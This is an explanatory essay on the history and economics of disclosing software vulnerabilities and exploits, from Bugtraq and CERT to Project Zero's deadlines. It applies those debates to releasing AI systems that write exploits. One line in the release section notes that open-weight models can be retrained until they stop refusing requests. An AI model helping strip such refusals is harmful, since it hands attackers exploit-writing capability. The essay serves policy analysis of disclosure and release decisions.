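# What exploit publication debates teach about releasing AI systems that write exploits

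## What has the argument over publishing exploits been about?

Vulnerability disclosure means telling others about security flaws in software. Someone who finds a flaw can tell the software's maker, tell everyone, sell the information or say nothing. Since the early 1990s, security researchers have disagreed about which choice leaves computer users safest. They have disagreed most about exploits, which are code or procedures that make use of a flaw, because an administrator can test her own machines with the same code that an attacker uses against someone else's. AI systems can now write exploits too, so the companies that build them have to decide who may use those systems. Much of the reasoning on both sides of that decision comes from older disputes about individual pieces of code.

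### The life of one flaw

In an invented example, a small company sells Postroom, a program that handles email for several thousand offices. Years ago one of its programmers left out a check on incoming messages, so a stranger who sends the right malformed message can take control of an office's mail server. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets someone do what its owner did not permit.

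On 1 March a researcher finds the flaw, and on 3 March she reports it to the company, known as the "vendor". The flaw is a zero-day, a vulnerability that has no patch yet. A criminal may have found the same flaw in January and been reading offices' mail ever since. Her find would then be a rediscovery, the independent discovery of a vulnerability that someone else already knows about.

The vendor releases a patch, a corrected version of the program, on 10 April. In an advisory published the same day, it lists the affected versions and urges customers to update. The advisory includes a CVE identifier, which labels the flaw in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Postroom's zero-day is now an n-day, meaning that a patch exists but many users have not installed it.

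On 14 April someone posts an exploit on a public website. On 16 April a monitoring firm records a break-in at a real office. This is the first sign of exploitation in the wild, which means observed use of an exploit against real systems. The time to exploit, counted from a vulnerability's disclosure or patch to its first observed exploitation, is therefore six days. It would have been negative if anyone had noticed the criminal's break-ins in January.

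Suppose a third of offices install the patch in the first week, three quarters have installed it by the end of June, and a few never do. The patch gap is the period when a patch is public but many systems have not installed it. In this story, the exploit appears near the start of that period.

Real flaws do not all follow this order. *How do we define Responsible Disclosure?* (Shepherd, 2003) summarises a seven-stage life cycle proposed by William Arbaugh, William Fithen and John McHugh: birth, discovery, disclosure, correction, publicity, scripting (when someone automates the attack) and death, when too few vulnerable systems remain to matter. People who argued about disclosure tended to describe the sequence that suited their case. In *Re: Pro Disclosure* (1994), the software engineer Paul Vixie wrote that attackers usually found a hole and used it widely before any defender noticed. Ranum's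 slides, *Script Kiddiez Suck*, present a "worst case" in which the discoverer announces a flaw, skilled hackers build tools for it and unskilled ones run the tools, with no patch at any stage. In ZDNet's *Do security holes demand full disclosure?* (2000), the researcher Weld Pond, an opponent of Ranum's, put the report to the vendor and the patch before any public notice.

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2001) offered a common measure for these cases in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*. He plotted danger against time and called the area under the curve the "window of exposure". Danger rises as more people learn of the flaw and jumps when somebody writes a tool that exploits it automatically. It falls after the patch, but never to zero, because some machines stay out of date. According to Schneier, both camps wanted the smallest area but disagreed about how to get it.

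An example with invented numbers shows why the two sides could disagree in good faith. Suppose that under secrecy the vendor takes 300 days to release a fix, with two break-ins a day, for a total of 600. Suppose that under publication the vendor takes only 12 days, with 40 break-ins a day, followed by four a day for 60 days as the last customers update. That makes 480 plus 240, or 720, so secrecy does less harm. If the vendor needs only six days after publication, the total falls to 480 and publication does less harm.

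### Descriptions, demonstrations and ready-made attacks

Brian Martin, a security engineer, distinguished three levels of vulnerability disclosure in USENIX's *A Note on Security Disclosures* (2000). The least informative notices named little more than the affected product and were often too vague for administrators to fix anything themselves. A full technical description explained the flaw well enough for a security team to understand it and often repair it, but included no code. The most complete disclosures included a working exploit.

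Exploit code also varies in how complete it is. A proof of concept, or PoC, is code that shows a vulnerability can be exploited. People use the term for anything from a simple crash to a full attack. For Postroom, a crash demonstration would be a message that makes the mail server stop. That would be enough to convince the vendor that the flaw is real and to check whether the patch works. A vandal could also use it to crash a server, but someone who wanted to read the mail would still have hard work to do. In a ready-to-use attack, that work is already done, and the user only has to supply a target.

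Much published code has fallen between the two. Martin noted that attackers had trouble with the first public exploits for a flaw in Windows NT web servers and another in a Unix file-transfer program. He believed this was why break-ins surged only some time after publication. In the meantime, other people had released further versions of the Unix exploit, which raised the odds that an attack would succeed.

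Schneier drew a moral line on this scale between demonstration code, which he thought taught people to design safer systems, and easy-to-use exploits, which he thought were irresponsible and possibly criminal to hand out. He admitted that the line was blurred, since administrators and intruders often want the same tool, as the quarrel over the network scanner SATAN had shown. These differences of degree also affect what studies find. A study that counts every PoC alike, including those that only cause a crash, may find little effect on attacks even if ready-made exploits have a large one.

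### From CERT's secrecy to coordinated disclosure

CERT, the Computer Emergency Response Team founded at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, was the first institution to handle vulnerability reports on a large scale. According to Schneier, CERT verified each report, alerted the vendors and published nothing until a fix was ready, so vendors had little reason to hurry. Some threatened researchers who wanted to go public, and many flaws went unfixed for years. Schneier favored publication, which may have biased his account, but many others made the same complaint.

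The alternative was Bugtraq, a mailing list that Scott Chasin founded on 5 November 1993, according to *From subversives to CEOs*, Goerzen and Coleman's history of hackers' entry into the security profession. At first the list had no moderator, so no one could remove details from a finder's message before it reached readers. Hackers wrote to it, as did people with NASA and university addresses. The list gave rise to the practice known as full disclosure, which meant publishing all details of a vulnerability, sometimes with exploit code, without waiting for a patch.

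Bugtraq's readers were soon arguing about CERT. In April 1994 Vixie defended it. Like its critics, he wanted details released sooner, but he saw no way to inform enough of the "good guys" without informing everybody, and he thought CERT's method did the least harm. Gream (1994), in *Re: Pro Disclosure*, replied within hours that attackers freely exploited the delay. He said CERT had known for about 18 months about a program intruders were using to capture network traffic before it issued a warning. This was an outsider's accusation about an attack tool, not a vulnerability, but both men assumed that attackers often had the knowledge first.

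Even on Bugtraq, few people wanted everything published at once. Hartman (1994), in *disclosure list announcement*, reported a poll of the list's readers that drew 25 usable replies. Seven favoured full disclosure on a timetable or in stages, and another three wanted it without trivial exploits. Only three supported it without mentioning any limit. Two were opposed, two preferred partial disclosure, one was undecided and seven stated no preference. The sample is tiny and self-selected, but the result fits the account of Rauch (1999), a defender of the movement, who insisted in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?* that telling the vendor first and disclosing fully were compatible, and that many people did both.

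Marcus Ranum, of the security firm Network Flight Recorder, attacked full disclosure in a keynote speech at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas in July 2000. *Silence the best security policy* (Lemos, 2000) quoted him as saying that full disclosure was creating "armies and armies of script kiddies", a scornful name for people who break into systems with tools they could not have written. Ranum called the toolmakers "weapons dealers". He complained that the crowd of amateurs made serious intruders harder to spot, and that many researchers looked for flaws only so that they could announce them. According to IT World Canada, he also disputed the main practical argument for publication, telling the audience that openness had made no appreciable difference to how quickly vendors fixed bugs.

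Mudge, a well-known hacker who had become a vice president at the consultancy @Stake, replied that companies could not defend themselves without the information. His colleague Weld Pond partly agreed with Ranum. He wrote that silence would mean fewer script kiddies but would favour a far worse threat, attackers who could find or buy their own vulnerabilities and then count on using them for months. He also conceded that publicity had not taught developers to avoid old mistakes and did not lead most users to patch.

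In his slides, Ranum suggested a neutral body that would start a countdown of perhaps 25 days when it received a report, and publicly score how vendors and hackers behaved. He preferred software that updates itself as a remedy. If a patch reached every machine almost at once, announcing a flaw would do attackers little good and bring the announcer little fame. He predicted that the problem would be over in five years.

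A month before Ranum's speech, a researcher known as rain forest puppy posted a disclosure policy to Bugtraq. In *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure*, rain forest puppy (2000) explained that he wrote down a standard of notice because vendors kept protesting that nobody had given them a chance, or appealing to an unwritten standard. The second version, *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* (2000), gave a vendor five working days to answer a report. Its list of questions explains that this was not a deadline to fix the flaw, as many readers had thought. A vendor that stayed in touch could expect more time, and the researcher and vendor were to aim for a joint announcement. The rules did not prescribe how much the announcement should contain, though the commentary called warnings without full exploit details futile, because other researchers would soon work out the missing details.

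CERT also changed its disclosure policy, and announced the change on Bugtraq in October 2000. It would now publish each vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed, with exceptions for unusual cases (CERT/CC, 2000). It would still not distribute exploits. In its experience, the number of people who could benefit from them was small compared with the number whom malicious users would harm, though it gave no figures for either group.

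In October 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, named five worms (programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves): Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001) pointed out that all five attacked vulnerabilities for which researchers had published step-by-step instructions. The worms used the published techniques, and in some cases the same file names and code. Patches had been available for as much as a year, but few people had installed them. Culp also argued that administrators didn't need exploits, just as a person with a headache doesn't need to know how to cause one before taking an aspirin.

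The copied code is good evidence that the people who wrote the worms used published work, but it does not show what they would have done without it. Culp accepted that clever people would go on writing worms, but he claimed that publication had put destructive ones within reach of novices. Schneier replied the following month that vendors belittled flaws until someone demonstrated them, and that only demonstration code could verify a patch. However, he agreed with Culp about easy-to-use attack tools, and Culp had said that he was not asking anyone to stop discussing vulnerabilities. By the end of 2001 the two men disagreed mainly about the middle of the scale, where a detailed description becomes working code.

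In February 2002 Steve Christey of the research organisation MITRE and Chris Wysopal of @Stake, also known as Weld Pond, tried to turn the emerging compromise into an internet standard. They submitted a draft, *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (Christey and Wysopal, 2002), to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. McWilliams (2002) reported for the news service Newsbytes that they withdrew it within weeks, after task force members objected that it did not deal with technical protocols. That July, some people who thought Bugtraq had changed for the worse started a rival, unmoderated list called Full-Disclosure.

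The compromise spread anyway, without a formal standard. It is now usually called coordinated disclosure, which means telling the vendor first and publishing after a patch or a deadline. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets the deadline at 45 days.

Coordination is also difficult because somebody has to decide who hears about a flaw early. Schneier had warned against creating an insider group, and in March 2003 an anonymous member of the Full-Disclosure list posted three reports that CERT had shared in confidence. One, about the widely used login system Kerberos, leaked two days before the official advisory and patch, according to eWeek's *CERT, Feds Consider New Reporting Process*. Dennis Fisher, also writing for eWeek, reported that CERT estimated about 50 vendors had had access to all three.

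### Claims that data could test

Much of the rhetoric in these exchanges was about motives and responsibility, which no measurement can settle, but both sides also made factual claims. Supporters of publishing have relied on four, and opponents mainly on two.

People who publish exploits argue that attackers already know about the flaws. Rauch wrote that attackers often had exploits for months or even years before the vendor heard of the flaw, and that others tended to find it while the vendor was still working on it. If he was right, exploitation should often begin before disclosure, or rediscovery should be common within the few weeks that a patch takes. The argument also requires the attackers who know early to cause a large part of the harm, because a flaw known to a dozen careful intruders is a different threat from one known to everybody. Bugtraq's moderator, Aleph One, made a similar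 argument about flaws that already have a patch. He told Martin (2000), in *Full Disclosure*, that attackers can study the patch and work out what it repairs, so withholding the details keeps them only from defenders. This holds only if many attackers can work out the flaw from the patch faster than most users update.

In 2000, the claim that vendors act only under pressure rested on personal experience. Weld Pond had recently seen Microsoft and Lotus produce fixes in two weeks, and he contrasted this with how vendors treated researchers who had no plans to publish. Ranum saw no general improvement. A fair test would compare how long vendors take to patch similar flaws with and without a threat of publication. It would also need to compare publishing exploit code with publishing only a detailed description, because the description might create enough pressure by itself. Schneier thought it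 would not, since vendors could dismiss a description without code as theoretical.

Supporters of publishing exploits predict that users will install patches faster after an exploit proves the threat, and by enough to outweigh the attacks that the exploit makes possible. Culp took the worms as proof that publication doesn't get users to patch. He had shown that many users stayed unpatched despite the published instructions, but even fewer might have updated without those instructions. Settling the question would require installation rates from before and after the release of code, which neither side produced.

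The publishers' last claim is that defenders need exploit code for testing and detection. Shepherd listed the uses: scanning a network for vulnerable machines, checking that a patch has worked, and writing signatures, the patterns by which a monitoring system recognises an attack. CERT's Shawn Hernan told NewsFactor, in *Full Disclosure*, that there were many better ways to check for vulnerability. The question was still open in 2005, when Aviram Jenik, whose company released exploits, asked on two mailing lists for administrators who could explain how public exploits helped their own organisations. An industry analyst had told him that they didn't help at all. *RE: Publishing exploit code* (Evanchik, 2005), one of the replies, gave three reasons: practice with such code teaches people to test their own networks, a damaging worm had taught everyone to use firewalls, and code makes vendors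 hurry. Only the first concerned an administrator's direct use of exploits. The claim justifies public release only if defenders can do something with exploits that they could not do with a good description or a vendor's checking tool, and only if there are too many defenders, or they are too scattered, for private sharing to reach them.

Opponents answer that published exploit code lets unskilled people carry out attacks. Russ Cooper, who ran a mailing list about Windows NT security, told eWeek that most attackers were not clever enough to write exploits and waited for others to release them. Schneier accepted that once a tool is written, people can copy it for free and use it without the skill to write it. If the claim is true, attacks should rise more after the release of code than after the release of a description, and unskilled newcomers should account for the rise.

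In an early attempt to test whether publishing exploits leads to attacks, Martin used daily counts of defaced web pages from November 1998 to September 2000. He compared the average for the 14 days before each of eight exploits was released with the average for the 28 days after. In several cases defacements rose soon after the release, and during the summer of 2000, when two exploits aimed mainly at Linux came out, vandals shifted from Windows machines to Linux ones. The shift is more persuasive evidence than the rises, because a general growth in vandalism would not explain it. But defacement was growing anyway, and Martin had no comparison group of similar flaws without public code. He also pointed out that vandals want an audience. Intruders with private exploits avoid attention, so their victims would not appear in his counts.

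The opponents' other claim is that most users patch too late to benefit. This claim depends on many machines still being vulnerable when attacks using the public code begin, and on a delay in publication helping to protect them. If researchers hold back an exploit for a month and users patch half of the vulnerable machines in that time, the delay protects many people. But if the only machines left are ones that nobody will ever update, the delay only postpones the attacks on them. The pace of patching over time therefore matters as much as the number of machines unpatched on any given day.

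Several of these claims can be true at once. Published exploit code may push vendors to patch faster and also help novices attack systems. Whether publishing does more good than harm would then depend on the sizes of the two effects, as in the arithmetic about break-ins.

### What releasing an exploit-writing system can mean

An exploit-writing system is an AI model or agent that can produce working exploits with little or no human help. An agent here is a model that can run programs, look at the results and try again. The developer of such a system chooses who can ask it for exploit code, including code for flaws that nobody has found yet, whereas a researcher who has written an exploit chooses whether to publish code for one flaw. "Release" can mean at least three arrangements, which leave the developer with very different amounts of control.

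Under hosted access, the model stays on its developer's servers and customers send it requests over the internet. The developer can monitor use, block some kinds of request, close an account or withdraw the model altogether. The developer may still fail to notice misuse, since a request to test one's own server can look just like a request to attack someone else's. Withdrawing the model only partly reverses its release, because customers keep what they have already obtained, such as a finished exploit.

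Defender-first access means giving a model to selected defenders before wider release. They might be the maintainers of widely used software, or the security teams of hospitals and banks. The hope is that these defenders will find and patch flaws before others can use a similar model to attack them. They may well use the model on the developer's servers, so defender-first access can be a form of hosted access that a small group gets early. Like the early warnings that CERT gave to vendors, it raises the questions of whom to include and how long their head start should last.

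With open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download them, run the model on their own computers and alter it, for instance by training it further until it no longer refuses certain requests. Defenders gain a tool they can use in private and that no company can take away. Attackers gain the same tool, and the developer cannot watch what they do with it or recall the copies.

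A developer can also widen access in stages, starting with selected defenders, opening hosted access to paying customers some months later, and publishing the weights last or never. The effect of these restrictions depends partly on substitutes, meaning other systems or routes that give an actor about the same capability as the withheld model. The more easily attackers can find a substitute, the less a developer prevents by withholding its model, much as Rauch had argued about flaws that intruders already knew.

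## Does the threat of publication make vendors fix flaws sooner?

In 2000, Weld Pond and Marcus Ranum had only their impressions of whether publicity made vendors fix flaws sooner. Over the next ten years, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, where CERT is based, worked out why a vendor might delay a patch and then measured how vendors responded to disclosure.

### Why a vendor waits

When an intruder reads the mail of an office that uses Postroom, the office suffers most of the damage. The vendor may lose some sales and goodwill, but it also has to pay for the patch. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, built a model of this mismatch. A body acting in the public interest, such as CERT, announces that it will publish a flaw T days after the report. The vendor knows T and chooses τ (tau), the day on which it releases a patch. In simplified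 notation, it tries to make this sum as small as possible:

V = C(τ) + λL(τ, T)

C(τ) is the cost of developing the patch. It falls as the vendor takes longer, because hurrying means overtime and programmers pulled off other work. L(τ, T) is the amount customers can expect to lose to attacks. It grows with every day that passes without a patch, and faster after day T, when any attacker can read about the flaw. The share of this loss that comes back to the vendor is λ (lambda), a number between 0 and 1. Society bears all of the loss, so the public body wants to minimise a different sum:

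S = C(τ) + L(τ, T)

If λ is less than 1, another day's delay costs the vendor less than it costs everyone together, and the vendor patches too late.

An invented example shows how a deadline can help. Suppose a patch for Postroom costs $3.6 million divided by the number of days the vendor takes, so a 60-day patch costs $60,000 and a 120-day patch costs $30,000. Customers lose $1,000 a day while the flaw is secret, because a few attackers may have found it, and $9,000 a day once it is public. The losses stop when the patch comes out, and the vendor bears a quarter of them.

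| Policy | Day of patch | Cost of patch | Customers' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy until the patch | 120 | $30,000 | $120,000 | $150,000 |
| Publication after 60 days | 60 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Immediate publication | 40 | $90,000 | $360,000 | $450,000 |

If the flaw stays secret, the vendor takes 120 days instead of 60, because the delay saves it $30,000 in development and costs it only $15,000, its quarter share of the extra losses. With a 60-day deadline, each day late would cost the vendor $2,250 and save it less than $1,000, so it delivers the patch on day 60. Immediate publication produces the fastest patch but does by far the most harm, because anyone can exploit the flaw during the 40 days before the patch arrives.

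In the 60-day case, the threat of publication is enough to make the vendor patch in time, so nobody publishes an unpatched flaw. Arora and colleagues found that the best deadline is sometimes one that the vendor exactly meets, as it does here. They also considered patch quality, which affects how many customers install a patch, and found that giving a vendor more time does not always improve it.

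The best deadline depends on quantities that nobody knows precisely, especially how likely attackers are to find the flaw on their own. If customers were already losing $4,000 a day while the flaw was secret, the best deadline in the example would fall from 60 days to 40. The threat must also be credible, because a vendor that expects an extension whenever it asks will act much as it would under secrecy.

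### What vendors did after disclosure

Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, tested whether the threat of publication makes real vendors patch sooner. They used records of 420 vulnerabilities from CERT and from SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. Several vendors often ship the same faulty code, so the data included 1,429 vendor-vulnerability pairs, each with its own patching time.

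The researchers used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a vendor releases a patch on a given day if it has not already done so, and they let that chance change once the flaw became public. Disclosure made the patching rate about two and a half times as high. For example, if a vendor's daily chance of releasing a patch rose from 1% to 2.5%, the average wait for a patch would fall from 100 days to 40. The researchers estimated that vendors released patches about 35 days earlier under instant disclosure. They also found that open-source vendors patched faster than others, and that vendors responded faster to severe flaws.

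This is much better evidence than the recollections on either side in 2000, but the disclosures weren't randomized. CERT negotiates publication dates with vendors, so a nearly finished patch can bring a disclosure forward. The data would then show a patch soon after disclosure even if publicity made no difference. People may also publish early because attacks have begun, and the vendor may be reacting to the attacks. Either would make the effect of disclosure look larger than it is.

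CERT's 45-day rule probably biases the estimate in the opposite direction, because many vendors whose flaws were still secret already faced a deadline. The difference in patching speed between publication and permanent secrecy could therefore be larger than the difference in the data. For the same reason, the estimate mainly measures the effect of actual disclosure and is weaker evidence about the effect of threatening it.

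The data also come from the early 2000s, when many vendors had no team for handling reports and few programs updated themselves. A vendor that now routinely fixes flaws quickly has less room to speed up, so the figure of 35 days is less reliable than the direction of the effect.

### Deadlines in practice

Some people criticized CERT's 45-day wait before publication as too long. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Government Technology that attackers did not need 45 days. CERT/CC tells vendors that it allows some negotiation over the date because its goal is to keep users safe.

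Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, has been stricter. It gave vendors 90 days, and according to Project Zero (2019), each report included the sentence "This bug is subject to a 90 day disclosure deadline." ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws* reported that in 2021 the team began to hold back technical details for 30 days after a timely patch, so that users had time to install it. Project Zero's *90+30 policy* also allowed a 14-day grace period for a vendor whose patch was nearly ready. If attackers were already using the flaw, the vendor had only seven days. The security firm VulnCheck allows 120 days with no extensions, but it too allows only seven when it sees exploitation.

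Project Zero has a good record of getting flaws fixed. Schoen (2022), writing for the team, counted 376 flaws reported under its 90-day deadline from 2019 to 2021, of which vendors had fixed 351 (93.4%). The average time to a fix was 67 days in 2019, 54 in 2020 and 52 in 2021, according to Techzine's *Software vendors fix security bugs in 52 days on average*. It had been about 80 days in 2018. Only one flaw missed its deadline in 2021, though 14% needed the grace period, according to the team's summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Vendors are Fixing Security Flaws Faster*.

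It is harder to say how much of this the deadline caused, because the record has no comparison group of similar flaws reported without a deadline. Schoen warned that the samples were small, and that a change in what the researchers chose to examine could move the averages as much as a change in vendors' behaviour. Speeds also varied widely under the same threat. In 2021 the Linux Foundation took 15 days on average and Microsoft took 76. The use of the grace period is better evidence that the deadline has an effect. If one flaw in seven gets its patch just after day 90, and almost none gets it after day 104, vendors are probably timing their patches to meet the deadline.

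A chip maker may fix its driver promptly, while the phone makers that use the driver take months to pass the fix on. In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial aimed at this delay. Willis (2025) announced that about a week after each report, the team would publicly name the vendor and product and say when the deadline expired. This was meant to alert the companies that use the product, so that they could ask about the fix. Big Sleep, a Google project that uses AI to find flaws, adopted the same trial.

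A larger change followed on 13 November 2026, mainly because of AI. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced that Project Zero would publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor had fixed it. The limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. She argued that AI had made it more likely that several parties, some of them malicious, would find the same flaw. In the model's terms, customers now lose more while a flaw is secret, so the best deadline is shorter. She also wrote that attackers could now work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that the extra 30 days no longer protected anyone.

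The new rule also gives vendors a reason to patch well before the deadline, because an earlier patch now gives customers more time to update before the details come out. Under the old policy, the details stayed private for 30 days after the patch, so a vendor that patched on day 83 could count on them staying private until day 113. Now they come out on day 90, which leaves its customers a week to update. If the vendor patches on day 47 instead, they have 43 days. This matters less if attackers can learn everything from the patch, as Silvanovich believes.

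Three days later the AI developer Anthropic, whose models find flaws in other organisations' software, shortened its own limit. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts it from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for all others, starting with reports made in January 2027. Anthropic gave much the same reason and said it was already seeing more rediscovery.

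The two policies differ on whether severity should affect the deadline. Silvanovich rejected severity as a basis for deadlines because attackers are no more likely to find a severe flaw than a mild one. That is true, but the expected loss is the chance of discovery multiplied by the damage, and severity raises the damage. Anthropic's shorter window for serious flaws therefore fits the model better. The difference may not matter much for Project Zero, since it reports only flaws of substantial severity.

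### A description or an exploit

CERT's experience is some evidence that the threat of publishing a description makes vendors act sooner, contrary to Schneier's view that they dismiss a description without code. CERT published only descriptions, and Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang found that vendors responded faster to the flaws it disclosed than to those it did not. CERT may have picked the flaws that mattered most, which would explain part of the difference. But vendors clearly did not need CERT to publish an attack to act.

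Project Zero's record cannot settle the question, because vendors that miss its deadline face publication of a full technical report, which can include proof-of-concept code. Its 2025 trial is closer to a test of minimal disclosure. Willis promised to release no technical details or code before the deadline, so any early pressure would come from the news that a flaw existed. The November 2026 announcement does not report how well this worked.

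The Postroom example suggests when the threat of publishing exploit code could make a vendor patch sooner. With a public description, customers lost $9,000 a day, which was already enough to make the vendor meet a 60-day deadline, so threatening to publish code would not have produced an earlier patch. Suppose instead that a description raises the losses to only $3,000 a day, because few attackers can turn it into a working attack. The vendor's share of the losses is then $750 a day, and it lets the deadline pass and patches on about day 69. If it expected published code to raise the losses to $4,000 a day or more, it would patch on day 60. But if a vendor misses the deadline anyway, publishing the code increases its customers' losses.

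Sharing exploit code privately can achieve much of what Schneier wanted from publishing it. A finder can send a sceptical vendor a working demonstration, and the vendor can use it to check the patch. In October 2026 the AI developer OpenAI proposed a process for critical flaws in widely used software that relies on this kind of sharing. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* (Zorz, 2026) described a process in which the software's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw early, and each participant receives only what its job requires, which can include working proof-of-concept exploits. Private sharing can convince a vendor that doubts a flaw is real, but it puts no pressure on one that believes the report and still prefers to wait. The evidence from CERT suggests that the threat of publishing a description is often enough to make such a vendor act.

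### When maintainers cannot keep up

This assumes that a vendor could patch sooner if it wanted to. Suppose instead that Postroom's vendor has only two programmers who understand the faulty code, and that they need at least 90 days even under threat. A 60-day deadline would then expose customers to a public, unpatched flaw for a month, raising the total cost to $370,000, compared with $150,000 under secrecy. A 90-day deadline would still help, reducing the cost to $130,000. So the same threat can help if the vendor is able to patch sooner but unwilling, and do harm if it can't.

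AI makes this problem more common because it produces so many reports. Silvanovich wrote that her team was finding several flaws a week in products where it had once found a few a year. Suppose a volunteer project receives ten reports a week and can fix four. After six weeks it has 36 unfixed flaws, which will take nine weeks to fix. If the volunteers take reports in order, a flaw reported then will miss a 60-day deadline. A deadline can change which flaws they fix first, but not how many they can fix each week.

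Changing the order in which vendors fix flaws may also do harm. Vendors that Project Zero consulted worried that an aggressive deadline would put the flaws it reported ahead of more severe ones from other sources, and that some vendors would stop trying once they saw they could not meet the limit. Project Zero chose to shorten its limit in steps partly for these reasons. With more than a year's notice of the 30-day rule, a large company can hire staff, automate its tests or find ways to switch off the faulty part of a program until the patch is ready. The threat can thus increase the vendor's capacity to fix flaws, which it could not do in the few weeks available for a single flaw. It is reasonable to expect this of Apple or Microsoft, but a volunteer who maintains a free library in the evenings has no budget to expand.

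Even an able and willing project can need more than 30 days when many organisations depend on it. OpenAI's proposal grew out of its response to two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. That response took two months, according to Zorz, and the proposal includes time for distributors to adapt the fix to older versions and for hosting companies to test temporary protections. Waiting was also risky because different teams could find the same flaws. Researchers at the firm Calif had found one with an OpenAI model, and another firm, Wiz, found both independently. OpenAI has not decided how long the window should be and is asking maintainers and operators for advice.

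Overload also makes it harder for the finder to carry out its threat to publish. When Anthropic announced its shorter windows, it had not published some serious flaws that were already past the old 90-day deadline. It gave their maintainers 30 more days. That was probably better for users than publishing at once, but maintainers who have seen one deadline slip have some reason to expect that the next will too. The new policy has exceptions for flaws that nobody can fix quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure, and does not cover AI findings that no human has reviewed.

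Anthropic also tries to reduce the work of fixing flaws. It includes a patch or temporary fix with a report when it can, and agrees on a pace with maintainers before sending a project many findings. In the model, a supplied patch lowers C(τ), the cost of fixing the flaw by a given day, so the vendor has less reason to delay and a weaker threat of publication is enough to make it act. A maintainer still has to check that the patch fixes the flaw and doesn't break anything else.

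## Does publishing a flaw bring more attacks, or only earlier ones?

The case for holding back details depends on attacks increasing once a flaw is public. In the Postroom example, which used invented figures, customers' losses rose from $1,000 to $9,000 a day when the flaw was published. Researchers have tried to measure the real increase by counting attacks on flaws at different stages of disclosure.

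Attacks can rise after publication because it prompts attacks that would never have happened otherwise, or because it makes attacks that were coming anyway happen sooner. If it mostly makes them happen sooner, then secrecy mainly delays attacks, and the delay helps only if people use it to protect their machines.

### Why a patch can attract attackers

Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000), in *Windows of Vulnerability*, expected intrusions to follow a curve much like Schneier's window of exposure, with a fall once the vendor released a fix. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, were less sure about the fall, because a patch can also help attackers to develop an exploit. They set out the attacker's choice in a short model. In slightly simplified notation, an attack pays if

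κ[ρn(1 − θ) − c] > C₀

The attacker can try κ (kappa) machines. A share n of all machines have the flaw, and a share θ (theta) of those are patched, so each attempt succeeds with probability n(1 − θ). A success is worth ρ (rho) to the attacker, each attempt costs c, and writing or obtaining an exploit has a one-off cost of C₀. The total number of attacks depends on how many attackers know about the flaw and how many of them would profit from an attack.

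Suppose that one machine in ten runs Postroom, and that an attacker can try 10,000 machines at a cost of one cent each. If a break-in is worth $5 and nobody has patched, the attacker can expect to gain $4,900, which is less than the $6,000 it would cost to develop the exploit. The vendor then releases a patch, which shows where the missing check was and cuts the cost of developing an exploit to $2,000. The attack is now profitable until 58% of Postroom's customers have installed the patch. If only a third of them do so in the first week, the patch has made an unprofitable attack profitable for a while.

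Publishing a flaw without a patch tells more attackers about it and makes exploits easier to develop, but it also lets users take precautions, such as switching off the faulty feature. Arora and colleagues concluded that they could not tell from theory which effect would be larger, so they counted attacks.

### Fourteen decoy machines

Arora and colleagues used honeypots, which are decoy machines connected to the internet to attract attackers. A honeypot has no legitimate users, so researchers do not have to separate attacks from ordinary traffic. The 14 honeypots ran Windows, Linux and two other operating systems. The researchers analysed traffic from nine periods of five to seven days each between November 2002 and December 2003.

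They also picked 328 flaws at random from a public catalogue and classified each one, in each period, as secret, published without a patch, or patched. A program then compared the recorded traffic with attack signatures to count the attempts to exploit each flaw. Only 153 of the 2,952 combinations of flaw and period included any attacks, and those attacks involved just 44 of the 328 flaws.

The simplest analysis compared how attacks on published and secret flaws changed from one period to the next. Secret flaws served as a control group to account for any general rise or fall in attacks. By this estimate, on average, publishing a flaw increased attacks by 0.74 per host per day, and patching a flaw that was already public decreased them by 0.48.

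Both figures depend on a sign error. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 to 0.28 a day between the third and fourth periods, but the calculation treats this as a rise of 1.96. Correcting the sign reduces the effect of publication to about 0.25 and the effect of the patch to nearly zero. That 0.25 depends on a single change in the control group, where attacks on secret flaws fell from an average of 2.38 a day in the first period, with a standard error of 2.22, to 0.11 in the second. Without that fall, the estimated effect of publication would be slightly below zero.

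A second analysis used two versions of a regression. One controlled for characteristics of the flaws, such as the operating system they affected. The other, which the researchers considered more reliable, used fixed effects, comparing each flaw with itself at other times. This removes lasting differences between flaws, such as one program being more popular than another.

| Method | Effect of publishing a secret flaw | Effect of patching a published flaw |
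|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison, as printed | +0.74 | −0.48 |
| Simple comparison, sign corrected | about +0.25 | about 0 |
| Regression with flaw characteristics | +0.17 | −0.50 |
| Regression with fixed effects | +0.11 | +0.17 |

*Changes in attacks per host per day.*

All four estimates of publication's effect on attacks are positive but small. The estimated effect of a patch changes sign between methods, probably because they compare different things. In the raw data, patched flaws drew 0.07 attacks a day, compared with 0.45 for published but unpatched flaws. But the two groups may have differed in other ways, and attackers may have preferred the software whose vendors never fixed it. Comparing each flaw before and after its own patch shows that attacks increase.

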